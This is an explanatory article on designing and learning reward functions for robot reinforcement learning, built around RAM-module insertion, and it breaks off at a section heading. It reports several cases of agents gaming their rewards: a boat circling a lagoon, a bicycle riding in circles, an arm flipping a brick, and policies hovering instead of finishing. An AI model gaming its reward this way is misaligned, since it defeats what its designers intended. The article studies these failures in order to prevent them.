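# Hand-designed and learned reward functions in reinforcement learning, and why learned rewards are noisy in high-precision robot manipulation

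## What is a reward function, and what is the difference between designing and learning one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program gets better at a task by trial and error, without being given the correct move at each step. A reward function assigns a number to what happens, and a training algorithm adjusts the program's behaviour to increase the total. The reward function defines the task during training, so any difference between what it rewards and what people wanted tends to show up in the program's behaviour.

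A hand-designed reward function consists of explicit rules or formulas that a person writes in terms of measured quantities, while a learned reward function is a model that computes the reward using parameters fitted to examples. Both can reward the wrong behaviour, and the risk grows when a millimetre or two separates success from failure.

### The parts of the problem

The running example is a robot arm that already holds a computer's RAM stick and has to press it into its slot on the motherboard. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained a real arm to do this with a system called HIL-SERL. Their settings provide example values for the standard terms.

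The **state** is everything about the arm and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including where the module and the slot are, how the module sits in the gripper, and which surfaces touch and how hard. The **observation** is the part of the state that the sensors deliver. In HIL-SERL, it consists of images from two wrist cameras, plus the position, velocity, force and torque at the tool. This gap between state and observation matters a great deal for rewards. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that an image can give evidence of an object's shape but leave its mass, friction or contact uncertain. A simulator has the exact state, including contacts and forces. Roboticists call this information privileged because a real robot usually cannot measure it.

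An **action** is one command to the arm, here six numbers that set how the tool should move and rotate. The arm receives ten commands a second, and an attempt lasts at most 100 steps, or ten seconds. The **policy**, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks the next action from what the robot observes. Robotics papers often write $s$ for the observation too. The **reward** $r_t$ is the number that the reward function returns at step $t$.

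Training does not maximise the reward at any single step. It maximises the expected discounted **return**, the weighted sum of rewards over a whole attempt of up to $H$ steps:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The **discount factor** $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Luo and colleagues set it to 0.97 for the memory module. If the only reward is a 1 on completion, seating the module at step 30 is worth $0.97^{30}$, or about 0.40, and seating it at step 90 is worth about 0.06. The formula therefore favours policies that succeed often and quickly.

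Many algorithms, including the one inside HIL-SERL, also learn an estimate of the return that will follow each action. They update this estimate using the sum of the reward just received and the discounted estimate for the next step. Repeated updates carry a reward at the end of an attempt back to the estimates for the actions that led to it, even if the reward was given by mistake.

Success also has to be defined. Luo and colleagues require the module to be fully in the slot without triggering the locking mechanism, so that the arm can pull it out for the next attempt. Slightly too much force tilts the module in the gripper, and too little leaves it not fully inserted. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained an arm on the same kind of task in *Event2Reward* and report an insertion tolerance of approximately 2 mm. Tolerance here means the error that still allows the insertion to succeed; *Tolerance-Guided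 Policy Learning for Adaptable and Transferrable Delicate Industrial Insertion* (2021) includes both misalignment and force error. The 2 mm figure is rough. *PAKT* (2026), which also includes a memory-module task, describes its tolerances as tighter than those of a peg with about 2 mm of clearance on the diameter.

### One task, three rewards

Write $d_t$ for the depth of the module in the slot at step $t$, and $D$ for its depth when fully seated. The simplest reward checks one against the other, with a small margin $\varepsilon$ for measurement error:

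$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d_t \ge D - \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is a **sparse** reward, one that pays only on completion. The formula is simple, but $d_t$ is hard to obtain because a motherboard slot has no depth gauge. The arm can compute its tool's position from its joint angles and compare that with the known position of the slot. The result is right as long as the slot has not moved and the module has not slipped in the grip. *Robust Multi-Modal Policies for Industrial Assembly via Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2021) similarly uses the tool's position to determine when a key is fully inserted in a lock. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (2019) avoids calculating position in one experiment by basing the reward for plugging in a USB adapter on whether the plug makes an electrical connection.

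A second reward uses distance. With $x_t$ for the position of the module and $x^{*}$ for its position when seated,

$$r_t = -\lVert x_t - x^{*} \rVert$$

This is a **dense** reward, meaning it gives feedback throughout the attempt. It requires both positions in three dimensions at every step, with errors well under the tolerance. A simulator has these positions, but on a real arm somebody has to build a system to estimate them. The formula also builds in the assumption that closer is better. A module jammed against the rim of the slot scores higher than one that has backed off to realign, although the second may go in sooner.

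The third reward needs no coordinates. A neural network $f_\phi$ takes the camera images $o_t$ and returns the probability that they show a seated module, and the reward is 1 when that probability passes a threshold:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f_\phi(o_t) > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The parameters $\phi$ come from labelled examples. The examples must cover the situations the policy will reach, and a seated module must look different from an unseated one in the camera view. For HIL-SERL, which learns its reward this way, Luo and colleagues typically steered the arm by hand for about five minutes to collect 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. Their classifier for the memory module takes both wrist cameras as input and is 97% accurate, but a classifier that always predicted "failure" would be 83% accurate on data in the same proportion.

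### Designed or learned, sparse or dense

A reward can be sparse or dense, depending on when it is given, regardless of whether its rule was designed or learned. The classifier in HIL-SERL, for example, is learned and sparse, while the distance formula is designed and dense. People easily confuse the two distinctions because a common reason for learning a reward is to get a dense one without having to write it. Nie and colleagues use a reward that is both learned and dense. Their progress model estimates from images and a written instruction how far an attempt has advanced, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reward comes from the change in that estimate.

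| | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| **Designed** | Check on measured depth; electrical connection of a USB plug | Negative distance to the seated position |
| **Learned** | Image classifier of Luo and colleagues | Progress model of Nie and colleagues |

Reward code written by a language model counts as designed, because it still consists of explicit rules over measured quantities.

Real systems combine cells. On their real insertion tasks Nie and colleagues add the progress reward to a sparse reward of 1, which a human operator grants on seeing the part fully seated. (They do this through potential-based shaping, a way of adding a dense reward that the theory of hand-written rewards explains.)

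Sparse rewards make the first success hard to find. When Luo and colleagues trained a policy on the memory module task without demonstrations or human corrections, it never succeeded. It reached a 48% success rate with 200 demonstrations and no corrections, and 100% in an hour and a half with 20 demonstrations and corrections during training. A dense reward can also provide the missing guidance. Nie and colleagues added their progress reward to the sparse reward on three precise insertion tasks, and the average success rate after 30 minutes of training was 60.0%, compared with 23.3% for the sparse reward alone.

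Designed and learned rewards tend to fail in different ways. A designed reward fails when the quantity it measures doesn't match what the designer wanted. A learned reward can fail when observations differ from the training examples, or when success and failure look alike.

### False rewards, random and systematic

A **false positive reward** is given for success or progress that did not happen, such as when the classifier returns 1 for a module that is a millimetre short of fully seated. A **false negative reward** is missing or low although success or progress did happen, such as when the classifier returns 0 for a seated module because of a reflection. The first example is also a **near miss**, a failed attempt whose final state looks almost the same as success. *PAKT* notes that partial insertions are common with memory modules.

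Designed rewards also produce both errors. For example, if the module slides upwards in the gripper, the tool can reach full depth while the module does not, and the depth check still gives the reward.

How much harm an error does depends on whether it is random or systematic. Suppose the observed reward in a state $s$ is

$$\hat{r}(s) = r(s) + b(s) + \epsilon$$

where $r(s)$ is the true reward, $\epsilon$ is a random error with mean zero that changes on every visit, and $b(s)$ is an error that stays the same whenever the robot returns to that state. Over $n$ independent visits the average of the random part shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. It slows learning down, and more data cures it. The term $b(s)$ does not shrink at all. A policy that maximises the observed reward maximises $r + b$, so training pushes it towards states where $b$ is large, provided that exploration reaches them.

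Errors that are random from one frame to the next can still create a bias. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, study rewards that flip at random with fixed error rates. If a check wrongly rewards 5% of unseated frames and wrongly withholds reward from 10% of seated ones, independently each time, a seated frame receives 0.90 on average and an unseated frame 0.05. The seated frame still has the higher average reward, but an attempt contains many frames. If a false reward does not end the attempt, hovering near the slot for all 100 steps collects an expected discounted reward of about 1.59, while seating the module once and stopping collects at most 0.90.

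Wang and colleagues correct for this by replacing the two observed values with rescaled ones, here about 1.12 for "success" and −0.06 for "failure", whose averages equal the true rewards. The rescaled rewards have higher variance, so learning requires more data. The basic version of the correction also assumes that the error rates are the same in every state, which poorly describes a classifier that is reliable far from the slot and unreliable in the last millimetre.

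Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study reward errors that depend on the state. In one of their examples, a program trained on a boat-racing game circled a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets, and lost every race. Its observed reward was high on every lap, so averaging over more laps could not have exposed the mistake. They also prove that no learning method can do well in the worst case without some assumption about which errors are possible. If a robot receives full reward in two places and one of those rewards is wrong, it cannot tell which from the rewards alone.

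The literature uses "noisy" for both random and systematic errors. Wang and colleagues use "perturbed reward" and "noisy reward" interchangeably for random flips. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) classifies both false positives and false negatives as noise, although the false positives it examines come largely from a similarity measure that consistently gives high scores to the wrong behaviour. Its experiments use games, not robot arms. When a robotics paper calls a learned reward noisy, it is worth checking whether the errors would average out.

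### What makes a task high-precision

Whether a task is precise depends on how large the difference between success and failure is compared with what the sensors can resolve, not on its size in millimetres alone. HIL-SERL crops its camera images and shrinks them to 128 by 128 pixels. If the crop spans 10 cm of the scene, one pixel covers about 0.8 mm, and a module 2 mm short of its seat differs from a seated one by two or three pixels, before any blur, shadow or obstruction by the gripper. An arm with accurate joint sensors can easily measure the same 2 mm if the motherboard is firmly fixed.

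At smaller scales, the joint sensors are not precise enough either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for High Precision Assembly Tasks* (2017) studies a peg and hole with a clearance of 10 micrometres and notes that inserting a part is hard when the clearance is tighter than the robot's position accuracy. Its method relies on force and torque readings. Contact can be hard to detect even without a tight fit, because two surfaces that touch and two that almost touch can give nearly identical images. The USB adapter is the exception because the outcome that matters is the electrical connection, which a circuit can detect directly, however little the plug moves in the last fraction of a millimetre.

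## How is a reward function written by hand?

To write a reward by hand, a designer picks quantities that measure performance on the task, puts them on a common scale, and adds them up with weights. The quantities usually correspond to the stages of the task. To insert the memory module, the arm has to bring it to the slot, line it up, push it in without too much force, and stop at full depth.

### A reward for the memory module

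Let $g$ be the gap in millimetres between the module's lower edge and the mouth of the slot, with $g = 0$ once the module has entered. Let $\theta$ be its tilt in degrees, $d$ its depth in the slot, $D$ the full depth and $f$ the contact force in newtons. A plausible dense reward is

$$r = \left(1 - \tanh\tfrac{g}{20}\right) + \left(1 - \tanh\tfrac{\theta}{5}\right) + 2\,\tfrac{d}{D} - w_f\,\tfrac{f}{50} + w_s\,\mathbb{1}[\text{seated}]$$

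The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the distance and alignment terms each approach 1 as the gap and the tilt disappear. The last term is a bonus that the arm gets only when the module is seated. This example uses $D = 5$ mm, a force weight $w_f$ of 0.5 and a success bonus $w_s$ of 10. These values and the forces below are invented for illustration.

| State | Distance | Alignment | Depth | Force | Bonus | Total |
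|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mm away, tilted 5° | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Hovering 2 mm above the slot, straight | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.90 |
| Half inserted, tilted 1°, pressing with 30 N | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | −0.30 | 0 | 2.50 |
| Seated, straight, pressing with 40 N | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | −0.40 | 10 | 13.60 |

The totals rise from state to state in the right order. The length scales inside the formula matter as much as the weights. With a scale of 20 mm, closing the last 2 mm of the gap adds only 0.10. Shortening the scale to 2 mm would raise that to 0.76, but the term would then be practically zero at 40 mm and would not guide the arm from that distance.

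### When hovering pays more than inserting

Training maximises the sum of rewards over the whole attempt, so giving better states higher rewards is not enough. For example, suppose an attempt ends when the module is seated, and otherwise runs for 100 steps, with a discount factor of 0.97. A policy that hovers above the slot the whole time collects 1.90 at every step, for a discounted total of 60.3. A policy that spends ten steps in the half-inserted state and then seats the module collects 21.9 on the way and 10.0 at the end, for a total of 31.9. Hovering has almost twice the total because seating the module ends the attempt, and no more small rewards can be collected.

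The bonus of 10 is too small, although it looked large beside the other terms, because it has to make up for the reward from every later step that the policy gives up by finishing. It must exceed about 49 to make finishing better than hovering. If the policy can hold the module just short of full depth, where it earns about 3.6 per step, the bonus has to be about 111 to make finishing better than waiting there for 100 steps.

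Setting the force weight too high causes a different problem. If the designer fears damage to the board and raises $w_f$ from 0.5 to 3, the reward for the half-inserted state drops to 1.00, well below the 1.90 for hovering. Touching the slot then lowers the reward, and a policy that has never seated the module has not received the bonus that would reinforce pushing further.

Instead of using a huge bonus, the designer can let the attempt continue after success and keep giving the bonus at each step. The designer can also subtract a constant so that every unfinished step has a negative reward, which makes the total reward higher when the policy finishes early. But if dropping the module also ends the attempt, the policy may learn to drop it to avoid further negative rewards.

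### A published reward for peg insertion

ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.peg_insertion_side* contains the official dense reward for an insertion task in ManiSkill, a robot simulator with a set of benchmark tasks. A simulated arm picks up a peg from a table and pushes it sideways into a box, through a hole that leaves 3 mm of clearance around the peg. The reward has four terms and an override:

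- up to 1 for bringing the gripper to the peg,
- 1 for holding the peg properly,
- up to 3 for lining the held peg up with the hole,
- up to 5 for moving the peg's tip towards the middle of the box, counted only if the arm holds the peg and both its tip and its centre lie within 10 mm of the correct line,
- a total of exactly 10 on success, replacing the sum of the others.

The condition on the insertion term is a gate, which designers use to enforce the order of stages. Without it, the arm could receive insertion reward for moving the peg closer to the middle of the box from the wrong side. The gate also makes the reward jump at the 10 mm threshold, from about 4.8 to 7.5 if the tip is at the face of a box whose middle is 10 cm further in.

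Inside the gate, an alignment error of a few millimetres barely changes the reward. A peg pressed against the face of the box 5 mm out of line scores about 7.60, even though the clearance is only 3 mm and the peg can't enter. A perfectly aligned peg at the same depth scores 7.69. The policy has to learn the value of correcting the 5 mm error mostly from later rewards, since only the aligned peg can go deeper and score more.

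A reward of 10 for success works well if the attempt continues afterwards, because no other state gives as much reward per step. If a training program ended the attempt at the first success, the hovering problem would return, because holding the peg just short of the success line gives a reward of about 9.6 at every step.

### Where the measurements come from

The ManiSkill reward uses the exact positions of the peg and the hole from the simulator, along with whether the fingers are gripping the peg. The policy may receive only camera images of 128 by 128 pixels. This arrangement is common because the reward is needed only during training, so the policy can later run without the simulator's privileged state.

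On a real arm, a force sensor at the wrist can supply the force term of the memory-module reward, but the gap, the tilt and the depth are harder to measure. For example, if the module slips upwards in the gripper by 1 mm, the depth term rises by 0.4 even though the module has not gone any deeper.

*End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh 2019) reports that, before learned rewards spread, most work on real robots either chose tasks that the robot's internal sensors could score or added special equipment, such as thermal cameras to track liquids and purpose-built vision systems to track objects. Each new task needed its own equipment. Motion capture uses several cameras to locate reflective markers, and it works the same way for any object that can carry them. An instrumented fixture measures the outcome directly, for example with a switch at the bottom of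 a slot or, as with the USB adapter, a circuit that closes on contact.

Some outcomes are hard to express in such measurements. Singh gives the example of draping a cloth over a box without wrinkles. When the reward was the gripper's distance from its goal position, the robot moved the gripper straight to the goal and failed to drape the cloth, because the cloth can't be draped by moving in a straight line.

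### Sparse rewards are easy to state, dense rewards are easy to learn from

A sparse reward needs only one check and leaves the policy free to find its own way to succeed. But all failures score the same, so the policy has nothing to learn from until it first succeeds. Suppose an untrained policy seats the module by accident once in 10,000 attempts. At ten seconds per attempt, the first reward would take about 28 hours on average.

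A dense reward gives the policy feedback from the first attempt, but every term builds in an assumption about how the task should be done. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa et al., 2024) describes the aim as a reward informative enough to learn from and sparse enough to rule out trivial solutions, such as the hovering policy above.

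*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) compares a sparse reward, which is 1 for success, with the official dense rewards on 12 ManiSkill tasks. Policies trained with the same algorithm for 50 million simulated steps per run had an average success rate of 0.17 with the sparse reward and 0.74 with the dense ones. Neither kind of reward produced a policy that solved the hardest task, plugging in a charger with 0.5 mm of clearance. Runs of this length are practical in simulation, but a single real arm receiving ten commands a second would need almost two months of continuous operation to make 50 million steps.

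The scales and weights in a reward are also largely a matter of choice. In one reward for the charger task, which a language model wrote as code, the weights of the seven guiding terms add up to 6.8, and success has a weight of 8.0. The distance term fades over 5 cm, so a plug 5 mm from its target still gets 90% of that term.

### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping adds a dense reward to the task's own reward. It is meant to speed up learning without changing the final policy, but careless shaping can change that policy. In a lecture on the theory, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) recounts the example of a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles because it was rewarded for riding towards its goal but not penalized for riding away.

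Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which can be any estimate of how good the state is. For a step from $s$ to $s'$, the shaping reward is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor used in training. If $\Phi$ is the negative distance to the slot, moving closer gives a positive reward and moving away takes it back.

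To see why the best policy stays the same, add up the discounted shaping rewards over an attempt of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and only the first and last potentials remain. The policy doesn't affect the starting state $s_0$, so if the final term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ is zero, shaping shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. The agent also can't increase its total shaping reward by looping back to the same state.

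In the proof that Klassen presents, $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Shaping changes this value to $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Since $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action available in $s$, shaping doesn't change which action is best.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any additive reward on transitions that lacks this form makes a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer who knows nothing about how the environment behaves can therefore be sure that such a reward is safe only if it has this form.

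The theorem has conditions, and practical training programs easily break them.

**The final potential must be zero.** In an endless task, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero if $\Phi$ is bounded. A robot's attempt ends, so the term depends on the final state. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) identifies this term as the part that can change the best policy. It gives Grześ's 2017 remedy, which is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero.

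Suppose a designer doesn't set the final potential to zero. The task reward is 1 for seating the module, $\Phi$ runs from 0 to 1, and a safety stop also ends the attempt. One policy jams the module and triggers the stop after 11 steps, at a potential of 0.8. Its leftover shaping reward is $0.97^{11} \times 0.8 \approx 0.57$. Another policy seats the module on its 61st step, at a potential of 1. It receives 0.16 for the task and 0.16 as leftover, or 0.32 in total. The failed attempt therefore scores higher than the successful one, although their true returns are 0 and 0.16. Setting the final potential to zero removes both leftovers.

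Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, extend the rule to attempts cut off by a time limit. They also show that adding a constant $c$ to every reward is the same as shaping with a constant potential of $c/(\gamma - 1)$. Because the final potential has to be zero, the shaping reward on the last step must be $c/(1-\gamma)$. With a constant of 3.6 and a discount factor of 0.97, this is 120, close to the large bonus that the hovering example required.

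**The potential must stay fixed**, because the terms no longer cancel if a program revises $\Phi$ during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews an extension that restores the cancellation by using the new $\Phi$ for $s'$ and the old $\Phi$ for $s$. Nie and colleagues, more simply, freeze their learned progress model before using it as a potential.

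### What the theorem leaves open

The guarantee covers which policy is best but not how quickly training finds it. Ng and colleagues reported much faster learning on small grid worlds. One of their potentials estimated the number of steps left to the goal, and another counted completed subgoals.

How much shaping speeds up training depends partly on the learning algorithm's initial value estimates, because shaping with $\Phi$ is equivalent to adding $\Phi$ to them. Müller and Kudenko tested this on a grid of 25 by 25 cells, using the true optimal values as the potential, which is the best guidance a potential can give. Training converged quickly from initial estimates of 0 but had not converged after 100,000 steps from initial estimates of 1 or −1. Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, proves that shaping can change one measure of how hard an environment is to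 learn by at most a factor of two. That measure is the reward a policy expects to lose while travelling between the two states that are hardest to connect.

Potential-based shaping can also penalize slow, careful movements. Müller and Kudenko derive that, with a positive potential, a step forward earns a positive shaping reward only if it raises the potential by more than $\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\Phi(s)$. Suppose $\Phi = d/D$ for the memory module and the discount factor is 0.97. At a depth of 4 mm, the potential is 0.8 and the threshold is about 0.025, which corresponds to 0.12 mm of depth. An arm that correctly pushes the module in by 0.1 mm per step therefore receives a slightly negative shaping reward each time. This doesn't change the best policy, but early in training it discourages the correct movement.

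### Why the discount factor belongs in the formula

Many designers would write the shaping reward as plain progress, $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, without the $\gamma$. If training still discounts later rewards, the terms no longer cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^{T-1}\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{k-1}\,\Phi(s_k)$$

The last term is new and adds up the potential of every state along the way, so the return favours attempts that reach a high potential early and stay there. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which introduces a learned reward for precise manipulation, derives the same result for long attempts and calls it the "Semantic Trap", in which the policy reaches a state of high progress and stays there instead of finishing.

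*Robo-Dopamine* describes the stagnating policy as accumulating reward at each step, which is slightly misleading. A policy that stays put earns 0 per step because its potential doesn't change. If the module can go straight from a potential of 0.9 to a potential of 1, where it is seated, finishing earns another 0.1 and is better than waiting. Waiting is better when the module must pass through a state of lower potential to succeed, or when finishing loses the potential already gained.

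Precise insertion often requires such a detour. Suppose the module has jammed at a potential of 0.9. To seat it, the arm must back off to 0.5, realign, and push in to reach 1. Backing off costs 0.4 immediately, and seating the module $k$ steps later earns 0.5, discounted by $0.97^k$. For $k = 20$, or two seconds, the total is

$$-0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.97^{20} \approx -0.13$$

Staying jammed gives a reward of 0, so it is a better choice than recovering. Recovery is better only if it takes seven steps or fewer. A separate reward for success can also make recovery the better choice, but in this example it has to be larger than 0.24.

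The forfeit arises when a program sets the final potential to zero, as the theorem requires, but keeps the plain difference. If the robot seats the module from a state with a potential of 0.9, it then loses 0.9 immediately. If it waits out the remaining 90 steps instead, discounting reduces that loss to 0.06. The success reward therefore has to exceed 0.84 for finishing immediately to be worthwhile.

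With the $\gamma$ in place, staying at a potential of 0.9 incurs a penalty of $(1 - 0.97) \times 0.9 = 0.027$ per step. This penalty makes the sum telescope, so the jammed attempt and the recovered one receive the same discounted total from shaping and differ only in the success reward. A progress estimate used in this way can guide the search for success, but without a separate reward for completing the task, the policy gets no higher return for finishing.

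## Why do hand-designed rewards become over-engineered and transfer poorly?

Designers rarely get a reward right the first time, so they train a policy, add or reweight terms when it behaves oddly, and train again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth et al., 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. Designers usually stop when the policy works in their current setup, so each correction suits that setup and may not suit another.

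A designer who sees the policy hover above the memory slot might raise the success bonus from 10 to 60. With a discount factor of 0.97, this is enough, because inserting is better than hovering once the bonus exceeds 49. With a discount factor of 0.99, later rewards count for more, so hovering for 100 steps collects about 120 instead of 60, and the bonus has to exceed about 103. A colleague who reuses the reward with a discount factor of 0.99 therefore gets the hovering policy back.

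Booth and colleagues speculate that large rewards, such as a huge bonus, make training less likely to converge when the learning rate is high. Other constants in the formula fit the hardware and the scene. The length scale of 20 mm suits an arm that starts about 40 mm away, and the force weight suits one particular slot. After a few rounds of tuning, the formula mixes what the task requires with what one training run happened to need, and a reader can't easily tell them apart.

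### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998). *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998) describes the balancing stage. The program received the bicycle's lean, how fast the lean was changing, and the angle and speed of the handlebars. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight. Its only feedback was a penalty for falling over. After an average of about 500 falls, it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

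The circling that Klassen recounts appeared in the second stage, because the new reward for riding towards the goal had no matching penalty. The circles had a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. *Policy invariant explicit shaping* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2021) reprints the original explanation: "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

A simple formula with the same flaw shows why. Let $\delta_t$ be the distance to the goal, and let the reward be

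$$r_t = \max(0,\ \delta_t - \delta_{t+1})$$

If the goal is far away, a lap with a radius of 20 metres brings the bicycle about 40 metres closer to the goal on one half of the circle and takes it about 40 metres further away on the other. Each lap earns a reward of about 40, although it ends where it began. This happens because the formula gives zero reward for moving away from the goal, whereas potential-based shaping would give a negative reward.

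### The robot that flipped the block

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov et al., 2017), a simulated arm had 7.5 seconds to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Policies that started with both bricks on the table and received a reward only for stacking never learned the task, so the team added rewards for intermediate stages. In the final version, a policy earned 0.125 for having its fingers around the brick, 0.25 once the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for stacking it. Smoothly varying terms guided the arm between these stages.

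The 3 cm condition is a proxy for a grasp, on the assumption that the brick can only be that high if the arm is holding it. While designing the reward, the team at one point measured the height from the wrong reference point on the brick. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) identifies that point as the bottom face. Turning the brick over raises its bottom face without a grasp, so the policy earned the grasping reward by flipping the brick.

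Popov and colleagues report two further failures from the same design process. In one, the reaching and grasping terms led to a grip unsuitable for stacking. In the other, as in the hovering problem, the arm held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before receiving the stacking reward.

The extra terms mostly made up for the difficulty of finding the first success. When attempts instead started at random points along the path of an already trained policy, the plain stacking reward was enough, and all ten training runs produced a reliable policy within a million steps. This method needs a trained policy or a human demonstrator to supply the starting points, but it avoids most of the ways the longer formula can go wrong.

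### How strongly rewards depend on the setup

Booth and colleagues measured this dependence in Hungry Thirsty, a small simulated grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The task's own reward is 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise.

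The team tested 5,196 sets of reward values under settings that differed only in the discount factor or the learning rate, and ranked them by how long the agents went without hunger. The rankings barely agreed between settings, with rank correlations from 0.04 to 0.12 (1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones). One reward gave 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 for everything else. Over 2,000 training attempts, it led to about 94,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, but about 13,000 at 0.99.

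To study the effect of changing the algorithm, the team tested each of 107 human-written rewards for this task with four standard algorithms: Q-learning, DDQN, PPO and A2C. The correlations between algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. In 30 repeat runs, one of these rewards led to an average of about 139,000 steps without hunger with DDQN but about 15,000 with A2C. The best reward differed for every pair of algorithms except PPO and A2C, which both did best with the task's own sparse reward.

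Chance probably explains part of the disagreement, because ten runs per reward are too few to reliably rank rewards of similar quality. But chance doesn't explain the largest gaps, which remained statistically significant when the team repeated those cases.

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with reinforcement learning training, mostly graduate students, spend an hour choosing a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. They tried about four rewards on average. All but one participant added guidance to the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward.

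Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. The study defines this as having an earlier reward that did clearly better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN for one that scored 1,031. The definition is broad, since a person who tuned for PPO may not care about DDQN, but this kind of overfitting matters to anyone who later uses the reward with another algorithm.

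Participants also made a more basic error. In 53% of cases, the policy that maximised the submitted reward wasn't the one the participant wanted. With one participant's numbers, the best policy was to stand at the water and drink indefinitely. Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. The study covers a single grid world, but if trained people make this mistake with four numbers, there is little reason to expect fewer mistakes in robot rewards, which contain many more terms.

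### Eight checks on published driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked for such errors in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They examined ten closely, in most cases with help from the original researchers. Failing any of the first four checks below indicates a flaw in the reward, while failing one of the others is a warning.

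| Check | Finding or example |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping: rewarding a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 publications |
| Wrong order: scoring a clearly worse attempt higher | 7 of 9 rewards score a crash above staying parked |
| Wrong risk tolerance | None of 9 requires safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Loopholes that policies learn | A car kept to the centre of the track instead of taking the best line |
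| Missing outcomes | Ignoring passenger comfort permits harsh acceleration |
| Redundant outcomes | Penalties for collisions and for repair costs count the same damage twice |
| Trial-and-error design | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description of the problem | 9 of 10 papers |

The check for the wrong order compares two imagined drives, one in which the car crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it never leaves its parking space. A reward function can give the crashed drive a higher total if the reward for progress before the crash exceeds the penalty for crashing.

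The risk check adds a successful trip and asks what success rate $p$ would make driving exactly as good as staying parked. With $G$ for the total reward of an attempt,

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrive}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Suppose parking scores 0, arriving 10 and crashing −20. Then $p$ is 2/3, so a policy that crashes on one trip in four scores better than one that stays parked. Knox and colleagues converted $p$ into kilometres per collision for nine published rewards. Even under the strictest, a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers would score better by driving than by staying parked. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where such a standard doesn't apply.

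Designers keep the crash penalty low because an untrained agent crashes often, and with a realistic penalty its best option may be to stay parked. A heavy force penalty can similarly keep an arm from touching the slot. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or raising the penalty from a low value to its true value during training.

### Moving a reward to a new robot or scene

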